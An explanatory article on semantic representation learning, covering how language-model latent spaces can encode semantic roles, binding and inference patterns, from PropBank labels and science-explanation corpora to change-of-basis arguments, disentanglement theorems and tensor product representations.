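# Semantic representation learning: aligning latent spaces with sentence roles and inference patterns

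## What the task is and the terms it uses

Semantic representation learning is a line of research on language models, programs that learn to process and produce text by training on large collections of it. These models represent a sentence as vectors, which are lists of numbers adjusted during training. The research aims to give those vectors a structure that people recognise in meaning: who did what to whom, and which conclusions follow from which statements. The problem of relating symbols to vectors is old, but the name is recent in this sense. *Bridging Compositional and Distributional Semantics* (Zhang, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025) uses it for the field it surveys, and *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (Zhang, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Manchester, presents a programme of experiments in that field.

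Zhang starts from two premises: animals require oxygen for survival, and a bird is a kind of animal. In substitution, a reader replaces "animals" with "birds" in the first premise and concludes that birds require oxygen for survival. In conjunction, the reader joins the two terms and concludes that both animals and birds require oxygen. The second conclusion depends on the first, since neither premise mentions birds and oxygen together. For both inferences, the reader has to find one term, know its role in the sentence, and leave the rest unchanged.

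A neural network need not have a variable for "animals", for "the thing that requires", or for the operation of replacing one term with another. In Zhang's account, such features are spread over many parameters and mixed with one another, so trying to change "animal" to "bird" inside the model can disturb unrelated parts of the meaning. The model may well still produce the right conclusion, but it remains an open question whether anyone can find where it represents "animal" and change that representation.

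### Encoder, decoder, latent vector, probe

Much of this work uses models that pair an encoder, which turns a sentence into a vector, with a decoder, which writes a sentence from that vector. The vector is called the latent vector, and the space of all such vectors is the latent space. The encoder and decoder are trained together to reproduce the input sentence. In Optimus, the model used in several of Zhang's experiments, the encoder is BERT and the decoder is GPT-2, both older language models. Its latent vector has only 32 numbers, which are all the decoder receives about the original sentence when it writes.

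Forcing the whole sentence through a single vector, or bottleneck, makes the latent space easier to study. An ordinary language model keeps a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer, and no single vector has to hold the whole sentence. These vectors can still be called a latent space, and researchers can ask the same questions about it, but they have many more vectors to examine.

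To find out what a latent vector contains, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes the vector as input and predicts some property of the sentence, such as whether the one who acts is an animal or a plant. If the probe does well on sentences it was not trained on, the vector carries that information in a form a classifier can detect, but the decoder may not use it.

### Predicates, arguments and roles

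Linguists describe "who did what to whom" with predicates and arguments. A predicate is the word or phrase, usually a verb, that states an event, state or relation. Its arguments are the participants, and the part each one plays is its semantic role. Semantic role labelling, which software now does automatically, means finding the predicate and its arguments and giving each argument its role. In the oxygen sentence, Zhang labels "require" as the predicate, "animals" as ARG0, "oxygen" as ARG1 and "for survival" as ARGM-PRP, a modifier that states a purpose.

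The numbered labels come from PropBank, a large collection of sentences in which annotators marked predicates and arguments. PropBank defines its roles verb by verb, so the numbers are only roughly comparable across verbs. When the choice of label is unclear, the *Arabic PropBank Annotation Guidelines* assign ARG0 to agents, causers and experiencers, and ARG1 to the participant that the event changes or affects. Higher numbers are less consistent. ARG2, for example, can be a beneficiary, an instrument, an attribute or an end state, depending on the verb. Even ARG0 is broader than the word "agent" suggests, since it includes an animal that requires oxygen, although requiring something is not an action.

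ARG0 and ARG1 are semantic roles, distinct from the grammatical positions of subject and object. Rewording a sentence can move a participant from one position to the other without changing its role. In "rabbits eat plants", the subject "rabbits" is ARG0 and the object "plants" is ARG1. In the passive version, "plants are eaten by rabbits", "plants" is the subject but still ARG1. The subject can also be ARG1 in an active sentence, such as "the ice melted", where the ice is what the melting affects.

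Then there are sentences in which nobody acts at all. In "an automobile is a kind of vehicle", the subject is "an automobile", and Zhang gives it the label ARG1. What the sentence attributes to it, being a kind of vehicle, falls under ARG2. Such sentences are everywhere in the data for this field, as Zhang's count of role labels in a corpus of science explanations makes plain:

| Label | Usual meaning | Share of sentences | Example (in italics) |
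|---|---|---|---|
| ARG0 | agent or causer | 32.0% | *rabbits* eat plants |
| ARG1 | patient or theme | 98.5% | rabbits eat *plants* |
| ARG2 | attribute, instrument, end state and others | 60.9% | animals are *organisms* |
| ARGM-TMP | time | 7.0% | a predator *usually* kills its prey to eat it |
| ARGM-PRP | purpose | 1.3% | a pot is made of metal *for cooking* |
| ARGM-NEG | negation | 1.2% | building nests does *not* harm the cacti |

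Only about a third of the sentences have an ARG0, and many have a subject labelled ARG1. Testing a latent space for "objects" by looking up ARG1 would therefore include many subjects. Zhang's wording could lead readers to make this mistake, because the thesis refers to subject and object roles and captions a plot of ARG1 results "Object". The labels come from an automatic labeller in the AllenNLP software library, so a finding that a latent space follows semantic roles strictly shows only that it agrees with the labeller's predictions, which may be wrong.

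The word or phrase that occupies a role is its filler, and a role together with its filler makes a role-content pair, such as ARG0-animals. Substitution requires these pairs because a vector that recorded a sentence's roles and words in separate lists could not distinguish rabbits that eat plants from plants that eat rabbits. Recording which filler belongs to which role is called binding, and it is the hard part of representing sentence structure as numbers.

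### The definition and its two demands

Zhang and colleagues define semantic representation learning as encoding the compositional, symbolic properties of meaning in a language model's latent space so that people can interpret the space and control the model through it. "Compositional" means that the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and how they combine. "Symbolic" means, roughly, that the parts behave like discrete pieces that people can pick out and exchange.

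In an interpretable latent space, sentences with similar meanings should lie close together, and different roles or categories should occupy separable regions or lie along different directions. This requirement draws on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model encodes a high-level concept such as "mammal" as a direction in its vector space. Researchers have found support for the hypothesis in word vectors, sentence vectors and the internal vectors of language models, but it doesn't specify what counts as a concept. For sentences, Zhang uses role-content pairs as the concepts.

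Controllability is the ability to edit a sentence by adjusting its latent representation. For example, adjusting the representation of "an animal is a kind of living thing" should let the decoder write "a tiger is a kind of living thing", with the rest of the sentence unchanged. Zhang and colleagues want to control tense and sentiment in the same way.

Meeting one demand does not guarantee meeting the other. Two groups of vectors can occupy cleanly separable regions even if every path between them changes the verb along with the agent. Conversely, a blind search might find a vector that decodes to the tiger sentence without anyone being able to say what the search had changed. The definition requires both, so it is stricter than most single experiments can test.

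Another edit in the survey turns "I love this movie" into "I hate this movie". Like the tiger edit, it replaces one word, but it changes the sentence's sentiment, which Zhang and colleagues class with topic as an informal feature. They class syntax and semantic roles as formal features. The distinction depends on whether the latent space explicitly encodes a structural representation of the sentence. Zhang later added reasoning patterns to the formal features, which brings substitution and conjunction within the scope of the task. The division is sensible. Sentiment belongs to a sentence as a whole, and a reviewer can convey it with a verb, an adjective or a sarcastic aside. A classifier can often detect it without representing who hates what. A role exists only in relation to a predicate, so a model cannot represent it properly without representing some of the sentence's structure. Much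 of the earlier work on steering text through a latent space dealt with informal features, using film and restaurant reviews.

By a logician's standards, though, the word "formal" is generous here. Zhang and colleagues write the oxygen sentence in logical notation as

$$\lambda x\,(\text{animals}(x) \rightarrow \text{require}(x, \text{oxygen}))$$

where *x* stands for any entity. If one reads this as a general claim about all *x*, and every bird is an animal, the conclusion about birds follows by logic alone. Role labels record neither the "any" nor the "if". They mark "animals" as ARG0 in "animals require oxygen" and would do exactly the same in "some animals require oxygen", from which nothing about birds follows. A latent space that encoded roles perfectly would still lack part of what makes the substitution valid.

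### Explanatory science sentences as data

These experiments usually use short English sentences about primary-school science. The material originated in *WorldTree*, for which Jansen, Wainwright and colleagues (2018) took 1,680 multiple-choice exam questions for the third to fifth grades of American schools and wrote out by hand why each correct answer is correct. They aimed the explanations at the knowledge of a five-year-old or below. At that level, an explanation of why thick bark helps a tree survive a forest fire needs to say that bark protects the trunk, but also to include basic facts, such as that a tree is a kind of living thing and that fire harms living things. The average explanation has about six sentences, each bare and explicit.

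Every sentence is also a row in a table. The original corpus has 62 tables with 4,950 rows, and each table holds one sort of relation or property, such as kinds of things, parts, causes, changes or requirements. The columns separate the participants. For instance, a table of changes can have one column for the thing that changes, others for its state before and after, and another for the mechanism, with connecting words between them so that the row reads as a sentence. *Red Dragon AI at TextGraphs 2019 Shared Task* (2019) gives an example from a table of habitats, a row with the cells "Grass snakes", "live in" and "grass". The second version of the corpus has roughly 9,000 facts in 82 tables, according to *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference* (2021).

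WorldTree lists the facts that an explanation needs but not how they combine. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a second corpus, EntailmentBank, that shows how they do. Its annotators arranged facts into trees in which, typically, two sentences yield an intermediate conclusion, which then serves as a premise further up, until the tree reaches the answer. The corpus contains 1,840 trees and 5,881 steps. Each step is meant to make a single inference, such as taking one taxonomic step, joining two facts or applying one rule. One step, again a substitution, goes from the premises that a reflective object reflects any light wave that hits it and that a mirror is a kind of reflective object to the conclusion that a mirror reflects light waves. Another, from the category that includes conjunction, combines the premises that animals need warmth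 as the season changes to winter and that thick fur can keep them warm. Its conclusion, that thick fur can be used for keeping warm as the season changes to winter, keeps the first premise's qualification about the season.

A step is good if its conclusion is one that "a person would typically infer". This is the everyday sense of "follows", which is weaker than logical proof. Zhang works with single steps of two premises and a conclusion and sorts most of them into ten inference types.

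Zhang gives two reasons for choosing this material. Facts like "an animal is a kind of living thing" reflect how people arrange concepts in hierarchies, and the sentences have complex meanings but regular syntax, which allows a controlled experiment. The second reason is stronger, because hundreds of simple sentences about animals make it easier to test whether a latent space separates "animal" from "require". Taxonomic facts, which are used for substitution, occur in 78% of the explanations that Jansen and colleagues wrote.

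However, this regularity also makes it harder to tell what a latent space has learned. When Zhang grouped the explanation sentences into twenty clusters, many clusters combined a topic with a stock pattern, such as animals and plants with "is a kind of", or physics and chemistry with "if" and "then". In a corpus like this, a word's role, the topic and the sentence pattern tend to go together. A latent space might therefore appear to separate roles when it is partly separating sentence patterns, and a probe trained on the same corpus would have difficulty detecting this.

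Jansen and colleagues left questions that depend on a diagram out of WorldTree, then dropped about 20% of the explanations because they required knowledge, such as spatial or mathematical knowledge, that did not fit the tables. Most of the remaining sentences state general facts about kinds of things, so they rarely describe particular people doing particular things on one occasion. Negation is also rare, as the role counts show. Zhang acknowledges that the experiments on separating roles did not cover complex clauses or idioms. Idioms would be an especially useful test. "Kick the bucket" means "die", and replacing "bucket" with "pail" loses that meaning, even though the two words are synonyms and fill the same role.

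## How the task differs from training for prediction

Developers train an ordinary language model to predict text, and the objective they use makes no mention of roles, categories or inferences. At each position the model takes in the text so far (the context) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the next-token loss,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(z_i \mid x_i)$$

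where $x_i$ is a context from the training text, $z_i$ is the token that actually follows it, and $N$ is the number of such pairs. Suppose the context is "animals require" and the next word is "oxygen". A model that gave "oxygen" a probability of 0.5 incurs a loss of about 0.69 at this position, and one that gave it 0.9 incurs about 0.11.

The same context can have several continuations, since animals also require food and water. Over many occurrences, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in which the continuations occur. The loss depends only on these probabilities, so two models that output the same probabilities have the same loss, even if one has a clear direction for "the agent is an animal" and the other spreads that information over a thousand numbers in a way nobody can interpret. This difference is central to semantic representation learning, because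 its definition concerns the vectors as well as the output.

Predictive training still produces vectors with meaningful structure. For example, the model places words for animals near one another without being given an animal category. How much semantic structure prediction produces by itself depends on where this geometry originates.

### How co-occurrence produces geometry

Words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, an observation on which linguists built what they call distributional semantics. Early systems counted how often words occurred together, put the counts in a large matrix, and factored the matrix to get a short vector for each word. Later systems trained a small network to predict words from their neighbours and kept the vectors it had learned. Levy and Goldberg connected the two methods in 2014, when they showed that predictive training also factors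 a matrix of co-occurrence statistics, without ever writing the matrix down. Its entries derive from pointwise mutual information,

$$\text{PMI}(w,c) = \log\frac{p(w,c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

which is positive when a word $w$ and a neighbour $c$ occur together more often than chance would predict.

*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) applies this idea to language models. In its last step, a language model computes $Wh$, where $h$ is the vector for the context and $W$ is a matrix with one row for each token. A fixed formula turns the resulting scores, called logits, into probabilities. Zhao and Thrampoulidis consider a table with a row for each token and a column for each context. An entry is 1 if the token ever follows the context in the training text and 0 otherwise. They subtract each column's average from its entries and apply singular value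 decomposition, which breaks a matrix into a sum of simple patterns, ordered by how much of the matrix each one accounts for. Under idealised conditions, the token and context vectors of a well-trained model align with these patterns.

Their toy example uses sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". The largest pattern separates plants, such as apples and tulips, from animals, such as dogs and sharks. The next separates mammals from other animals. The attributes divide the same way, with "hunts in groups" on the animal side and "uses sunlight for food" on the plant side. Larger patterns emerge earlier in training. A small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) could tell animals from plants after 20 passes through the data, but learned finer classes, such as "lives in water", only between passes 40 and 200.

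The categories in this example appear without any labels because an organism's kind limits what can sensibly be written about it. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024), an earlier paper in the same line of work, gives the general rule that training increasingly aligns the vectors of contexts when similar sets of words can follow them, regardless of how frequent each word is.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis also used two small datasets of less artificial text, drawn from simple stories and from Wikipedia, each with 1,000 words and 10,000 contexts. Individual patterns in these datasets had no meaning that a person could name. The researchers found recognisable groups, such as past-tense verbs, proper names and months, only when they combined the signs of the top five to seven patterns. So even where the theory fits best, one mathematical axis may not correspond to one human concept. The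 theory also treats every context vector as freely adjustable and assumes at least as many dimensions as there are tokens in the vocabulary, while real models have far fewer dimensions.

Under the alignment rule, swapping agent and patient may barely change the direction of a context's final vector. Much the same words ("tired", "fast", "hungry") can follow "the fox that chased the dog was" and "the dog that chased the fox was", so in the idealised model the two final vectors point in nearly the same direction. A real model needs information about who chased whom to predict the rest of the story, but it can store that information in the vectors for earlier tokens or at lower layers, and the loss does not depend on where.

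### The same predictions from a different code

A short piece of algebra shows how much freedom the loss leaves. Take any invertible matrix $A$, replace the context vector $h$ with $Ah$, and replace $W$ with $WA^{-1}$. The logits stay the same:

$$(WA^{-1})(Ah) = W(A^{-1}A)h = Wh$$

Every prediction is therefore the same too. Now suppose that $h$ has just two numbers. The first records whether the agent is an animal (1) or a plant (−1), and the second whether the sentence is in the past tense (1) or the present (−1). Let

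$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & -1\end{pmatrix}$$

so that the first new number is the sum of the old ones and the second is their difference.

| Agent | Tense | Original code $h$ | New code $Ah$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| animal | past | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| animal | present | (1, −1) | (0, 2) |
| plant | past | (−1, 1) | (0, −2) |
| plant | present | (−1, −1) | (−2, 0) |

In the original code, changing the agent from an animal to a plant means flipping the first number. In the new code, the same edit changes both numbers, from (2, 0) to (0, −2). Flipping only the first number there would turn an animal in the past into a plant in the present.

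Training often includes a penalty on large weights, which rules out codes that stretch the space but is the same for codes that differ by a rotation or reflection. For example, dividing this $A$ by $\sqrt{2}$ gives a matrix that preserves all lengths, so applying it doesn't change the penalty. The solution that Zhao and Thrampoulidis derive leaves the same choice open, because it contains a matrix $R$ that appears in both the token vectors and the context vectors and cancels when the model multiplies them.

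In the new code, features no longer align with individual coordinates, but a linear probe can still recover the agent by adding the two numbers and halving the result. Labelled examples are enough to find that direction and edit along it. For example, adding (−2, −2) to (2, 0) gives (0, −2), which changes the agent but not the tense. The loss of alignment matters a great deal if disentanglement means one dimension per factor, but much less if one direction per factor is enough. Distances are less reliable than directions. Without a penalty on size, $A$ could multiply the agent coordinate by ten, and two sentences would then count as close only if their agents matched, whatever their tenses.

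The rest of the network also limits the choice of $A$. Many networks pass their hidden numbers through a function that replaces every negative number with zero. With the original code, this function turns "plant, past" into (0, 1) and "plant, present" into (0, 0), so the two remain distinct, but with the new code it turns both into (0, 0), and no later matrix can recover the difference. A change of basis at such a point would therefore alter the predictions, which is some reason to treat individual coordinates there as special. The vector passed between a transformer's layers is less constrained, because the layers read it and write to it mostly through matrices, which can absorb a rotation. Normalisation steps limit this freedom too.

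In practice, separately trained networks learn different codes for similar content. In *SEMASIA*, Pandolfo, Grimaldi and colleagues (2026) collected latent vectors from about 1,700 image models and report that changing the architecture, training data, objective or even random seed can make the geometries incompatible. The models still tended to group similar images together and arrange the groups in hierarchies. Although these are vision models, the algebra would lead us to expect this pattern of stable groupings and varying coordinates.

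### Why more text does not settle the choice

Labelled examples solve the problem in the linear case. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello and colleagues study what a learner can do without labels. They assume that the data come from several independent hidden factors and that the learner sees only the data. The goal is a representation in which each dimension follows one factor.

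Their theorem states that with two or more factors this is impossible in general. For any set of factors $z$, there are infinitely many scrambled alternatives that produce exactly the same distribution of data. Locatello's doctoral thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), explains that changing one dimension of $z$ changes every dimension of the alternative. A representation that is disentangled with respect to one set is therefore entangled with respect to the other, and a learner who sees only data, even an unlimited amount, can't know which set is the true one.

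The matrix from the previous example gives the simplest case. If two numbers are drawn independently from a standard bell curve, their sum and difference, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$, are also independent and follow the same curve, so no number of samples is enough to tell which pair is the original. The theorem also allows nonlinear scramblings, which a linear probe may fail to undo. A language model is in much the same position as this learner, because perfect next-token prediction would determine the probability of every text and nothing else.

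It is less clear how far the theorem applies to sentences. It covers only independent factors, and a footnote in the later journal version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), says that a similar result is expected for dependent factors but has not been proved. Roles and their fillers are plainly dependent, since "oxygen", for example, hardly ever names the thing that acts. The theorem also concerns arbitrary data, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), from the same group, concedes that real data may have structure that leads some models to the right solution on their own. The group says a method needs either supervision or an inductive bias, meaning a built-in preference for some solutions over others. Training autoencoders on role labels is a form of supervision.

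### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) makes this freedom visible with networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs that pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel produces the whole image. Any neuron in the network can also be displayed as a picture, showing how strongly it responds at each position.

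One of the pictures is a skull from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. Visitors saw 15 images at a time and picked the ones they liked as parents of the next generation, with no target in mind. Kumar and colleagues converted the network behind the skull into a standard layered form, then took a network with the same architecture and new random weights and trained it with stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error. The trained network's skull looks identical to the original.

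The two networks have little in common internally. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in an early layer and persists, and separate neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the halves of the image do not match until the output layer. When Kumar and colleagues varied single weights, some changes to the Picbreeder network widened the mouth or made the skull wink, while changes to the trained network produced meaningless distortions. They call the disorderly kind of code a "fractured entangled representation". "Fractured" means that the network handles one regularity with several disconnected mechanisms, and "entangled" means that mechanisms that should be independent interfere with one another.

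Kumar and colleagues still found disorder in the trained network when they tried an alternative basis and when they changed the weights in random directions, a test that does not depend on the choice of basis. The Picbreeder skull still varied in meaningful ways. This is evidence against the objection that the trained network has an orderly code in a rotated basis. It also makes the result stronger than the change-of-basis argument, since here there seems to be no such direction for a probe to find. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such cases as representations that are equivalent under observation of their outputs but differ under intervention.

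The skull is weak evidence about language models. The network learned only one image, and Kumar and colleagues suggest that training on many skulls might force it to find the symmetry, though they did not run that experiment. The Picbreeder network also differed in more than its objective. It began small and grew, and people guided its development. Their evidence from language models consists of a few prompts. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong in all three when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer makes the mistake. Kumar and colleagues reply that a network can give correct answers everywhere and still be fractured, as the skull shows. They are right, but this means that better behaviour can't be evidence against the hypothesis, and only work on the internals of large models could test it.

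### Linear structure where the text is plentiful

Researchers who have looked inside language models often find more order than this. Park and colleagues put forward the linear representation hypothesis for language models, which holds that the models represent concepts as directions in their latent spaces. As a possible explanation, Jiang and colleagues proved that linear structure arises when certain word frequencies in the training data match, and that gradient descent favours such structure even when they don't. If this explanation is right, the usual training procedure already supplies part of the inductive bias that Locatello and colleagues called for.

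But the structure is uneven. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, examined 24 factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. For each relation they tried to approximate much of a model's computation with a single linear formula,

$$o \approx Ms + b$$

where $s$ is the vector for the subject ("Miles Davis") at a middle layer, $o$ is the final vector from which the model predicts the object ("trumpet"), and $M$ and $b$ are the same for every pair in the relation. They estimated $M$ and $b$ from eight examples. To test the formula, they used it to edit the subject's vector so that the model would predict a different object, such as "guitar", and counted how often this worked. They call the success rate "causality".

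They then counted how often each subject and object appeared together in the training text. In the OLMo models, whose training data are public, this count correlated with causality at $r = 0.82$. How often the subject or object appeared on its own correlated less strongly (0.66 and 0.59). Average causality exceeded 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had occurred together an average of about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in the smaller OLMo-1B. A relation that reached this threshold early in training usually had a good linear formula by then.

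OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time after seeing a few examples, but edits based on the linear formula worked only 44% of the time. Stars and their constellations had appeared together only about 21 times on average in the training data. The model could predict the answer without encoding the relation in the form that makes editing easy. A person would consider "is in the constellation" and "is the capital of" similar relations, so the difference between them in the model reflects the corpus more than the meaning. However, the result is a correlation across relations, and Merullo and colleagues did not retrain a model with altered counts to test whether frequency is the cause.

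In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) studied categories instead of relations. They took 1,049 items in 34 categories from 1970s psychology experiments in which people had rated how typical each item was of its category. For each of more than 40 models, with between 300 million and 72 billion parameters, they grouped the items' vectors with k-means, a standard clustering method, and scored the overlap with the human categories on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All the models beat chance. The average score was about 0.45 at the input layer and about 0.55 at the best layer. BERT-large, with only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60.

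The models captured typicality much less well. People regard a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin, so the vector for "robin" should be closer to the one for "bird". At the input layer, the correlation between closeness and human ratings was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most models that generate text from left to right, the type that now dominates. Shani and colleagues attribute the gap to training for next-token prediction. They may be right, but BERT also learned by prediction, filling in words hidden within a sentence, so the comparison is between two kinds of prediction. The models also differ in architecture.

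The paper's main claim is that language models compress concepts more efficiently than people do. It scores a grouping $C$ of the items $X$ by

$$I(X;C) + \beta\cdot\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c\in C}\sum_{i\in c}\lVert e_i-\bar e_c\rVert^2$$

where the first term is the information that an item's group gives about which item it is, and the second is the average squared distance between an item's vector $e_i$ and the centre of its group. Lower is better, and with $\beta = 1$ the models' groups beat the human categories at every number of groups. This is hardly surprising. K-means searches for groups whose members lie close to their centres, which is what the second term measures, and it does so in the model's own space. The human categories come from people who never saw those vectors. So the agreement on broad categories and the weak typicality scores are sound and useful findings, but the claim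 about efficiency depends heavily on the choice of yardstick.

### Whether good prediction requires meaning

One argument for training on prediction is that predicting text very well requires some grasp of what it means. A model that can complete "birds are animals and animals require oxygen, so birds require" with any animal in place of birds, including rare ones, is in effect performing substitution. Memorising each case would take far more capacity.

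Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, made a version of this precise. They were answering Bender and Koller, who had argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text can't learn meaning, because meaning relates text to the world. For Merrill and colleagues, one sentence entails another if the second is true in every possible state of the world in which the first is true. Their simplest case assumes speakers who choose at random, with equal probability, among the sentences they believe. Then $x$ entails $y$ exactly when

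$$p(xy) = p(xx)$$

which means that a speaker who has just said $x$ is as likely to go on to $y$ as to repeat $x$. Take "John has at least two cats" as $x$ and "John has a cat" as $y$. Everyone who believes $x$ also believes $y$, so the two probabilities are equal. In the other direction, some people who say "John has a cat" believe he has exactly one. They could repeat themselves, but they could not go on to say that he has two, and so the equality fails.

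Real speakers don't pick true sentences at random. Merrill and colleagues therefore turn to speakers who try to be informative and brief, as the philosopher Paul Grice held that people do in conversation. For these speakers, $x$ entails $y$ exactly when

$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\,\text{end})} = \frac{p(yy)}{p(y\,\text{end})}$$

where "end" means that the speaker stops. The right-hand side compares repeating $y$ with saying nothing more, and a repetition conveys nothing new. If adding $y$ after $x$ is just as unattractive, then $y$ conveyed nothing new there either, so $x$ must already have implied it.

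The proof requires a model with perfect probabilities and speakers who never benefit from redundancy. Counting sentences can't produce perfect probabilities in practice because it would take far too much text. Merrill and colleagues estimate that the test would need about $10^{10}$ sentences to handle four-word sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training data, and about $10^{17}$ to handle ten-word sentences. A trained model can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen, but whether its estimates are good enough is an empirical question.

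*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu et al., 2024) tested a score based on the equation on language models, including GPT-2 and several versions of Llama, using four general collections of sentence pairs. The score detected entailment better than chance, though far from perfectly, and models that predicted text better usually detected entailment better too. Unexpectedly, sentences implied by the previous one were more probable than the others, although according to the theory writers should avoid them. The predicted direction held mainly for sentences built to test "and" and "or" and, for the most part, for sentences about numbers.

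Merrill and colleagues found that people write redundant sentences far more often than their model of an efficient speaker predicts. In books, news, reviews and other texts, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences were already entailed by the preceding five, whereas the model predicts at most about 0.001%. They suspect that explanations are part of the reason, since a writer who explains something often states a conclusion that readers could have drawn themselves. Explanatory science sentences of the kind used in this field would be an extreme case. The reversal undermines the theory of speakers but not the broader idea that next-token probabilities contain information about entailment. If anything, it is reassuring that the models reflect how people write, even where that contradicts the theory.

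But both results concern output probabilities. A change of basis leaves every probability the same, so a model could pass the entailment test perfectly with any of the codes that the basis argument allows. The model's internal representations have to be examined separately. In one case that Kumar and colleagues discuss, training for prediction produced a meaningful representation, but not one built from reusable parts. Researchers trained a transformer only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it encoded the state of the board. Later work found that it computed this state with a large collection of local rules. One rule applied only if a piece had just landed on A4 while B4 and C4 were occupied, whereas a person would use one general rule for the whole board.

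### What prediction leaves open

Prediction and semantic representation learning both require information about meaning. Text about animals continues differently from text about plants, so a good predictor has to represent the difference, and a simple probe can often find it. The same is true of relations that appear often in the training text. Someone who only wants to detect such distinctions may not need a special training objective. Role and binding information is worth looking for in ordinary trained models for the same reason.

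An added training constraint matters most for controlling sentences by editing their vectors. Replacing "animals" with "birds" this way requires a known direction for the agent. That direction should also work in a sentence about rabbits eating plants; otherwise, the model has several representations of the agent. The next-token loss doesn't depend on whether a model has these properties. They may still emerge, as linear directions do for common relations, but training for prediction doesn't guarantee them for rare sentences.

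Autoencoders have the same problem as language models. Zhang and colleagues describe Optimus as passing the latent vector to the decoder through a learned projection, which can absorb a change of basis just as $W$ can. Training also pulls the latent vectors towards a standard Gaussian distribution, but that distribution is unchanged by rotation, so this pull alone does not favour putting the agent on one axis and the verb on another. Optimus can therefore reproduce a sentence perfectly even if its latent axes mix the two.

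Aligning the agent with a known direction in the latent space need not make a model worse at predicting text, because it can be done by choosing one code among several that give identical predictions. Forcing roles and fillers to be statistically independent would probably make the model worse at predicting or reconstructing sentences, because the two are correlated in the data, where animals are very often agents and oxygen almost never is.

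## Ways to write "who did what to whom" as a vector

Before training can give the agent a known place in a latent space, there has to be some way to write "the agent is a dog" in numbers. The simplest idea is to give every word a vector and add up the vectors of the words in a sentence. The sum records which words occur, but addition ignores order:

$$\text{dog}+\text{bites}+\text{man}=\text{man}+\text{bites}+\text{dog}$$

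If a sentence's vector is the sum of its word vectors, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" get the same vector, and no probe or decoder can recover who bit whom. The same problem arises with 4 − 7 and 7 − 4. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a challenge to the linear representation hypothesis, on the common reading that a model's vector is the sum of the vectors of the concepts present. Cognitive scientists call it the binding problem, usually when discussing the brain.

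One fix is to keep adding vectors but give each role-content pair its own, so that "dog as subject" and "dog as object" have unrelated vectors. The two sentences then have different sums. But 10,000 words and six roles would need 60,000 vectors, and learning one would not help the model learn the others. If "hedgehog" appeared only as a subject in the training data, the model would have no vector for it as an object. McCoy and colleagues think language models are unlikely to store pairs this way, mainly because they would need so many vectors.

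### Multiplying fillers by roles

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed building the pairs out of parts. Each filler has a vector $f$, each role has a vector $r$, and a sentence is the sum

$$T=\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i$$

where $\otimes$ is the tensor product (for two vectors, also called the outer product). It turns the two vectors into a table whose entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is the $a$-th number of the filler times the $b$-th number of the role. The result $T$ is a tensor product representation.

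Take dog = (1, 0), man = (0, 1), subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1), and leave the verb out for now. "Dog bites man" becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and "man bites dog" becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

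Multiplying the matrix by the subject vector recovers the subject, a step called unbinding. The first matrix gives (1, 0), the dog, and the second gives (0, 1), the man. Adding the verb requires a third dimension for fillers and a third for roles. *Learning to See Analogies* (2020) uses the example "Mary gave the book to John", which needs a fourth role for the recipient.

Unbinding was easy here because the role vectors were at right angles. Suppose instead that the object vector is (0.6, 0.8). "Dog bites man" is now

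$$T=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

and multiplying by the subject vector gives (1, 0.6), a dog with some man mixed in. Multiplying by (1, −0.75) gives (1, 0) again, because that vector has a product of 1 with the subject vector and 0 with the object vector. Such an unbinding vector $u_k$ exists for every role as long as the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Then

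$$Tu_k=\sum_i f_i\,(r_i\cdot u_k)=f_k$$

and the recovery is exact. *Geometric representations for minimalist grammars* (2011) requires the filler vectors to be independent as well. Asking who the subject is does not need this, but asking which role the dog has does, and a vocabulary of 10,000 independent fillers needs at least 10,000 dimensions. With too few dimensions for independence, unbinding can still be quite accurate, as McCoy and colleagues note.

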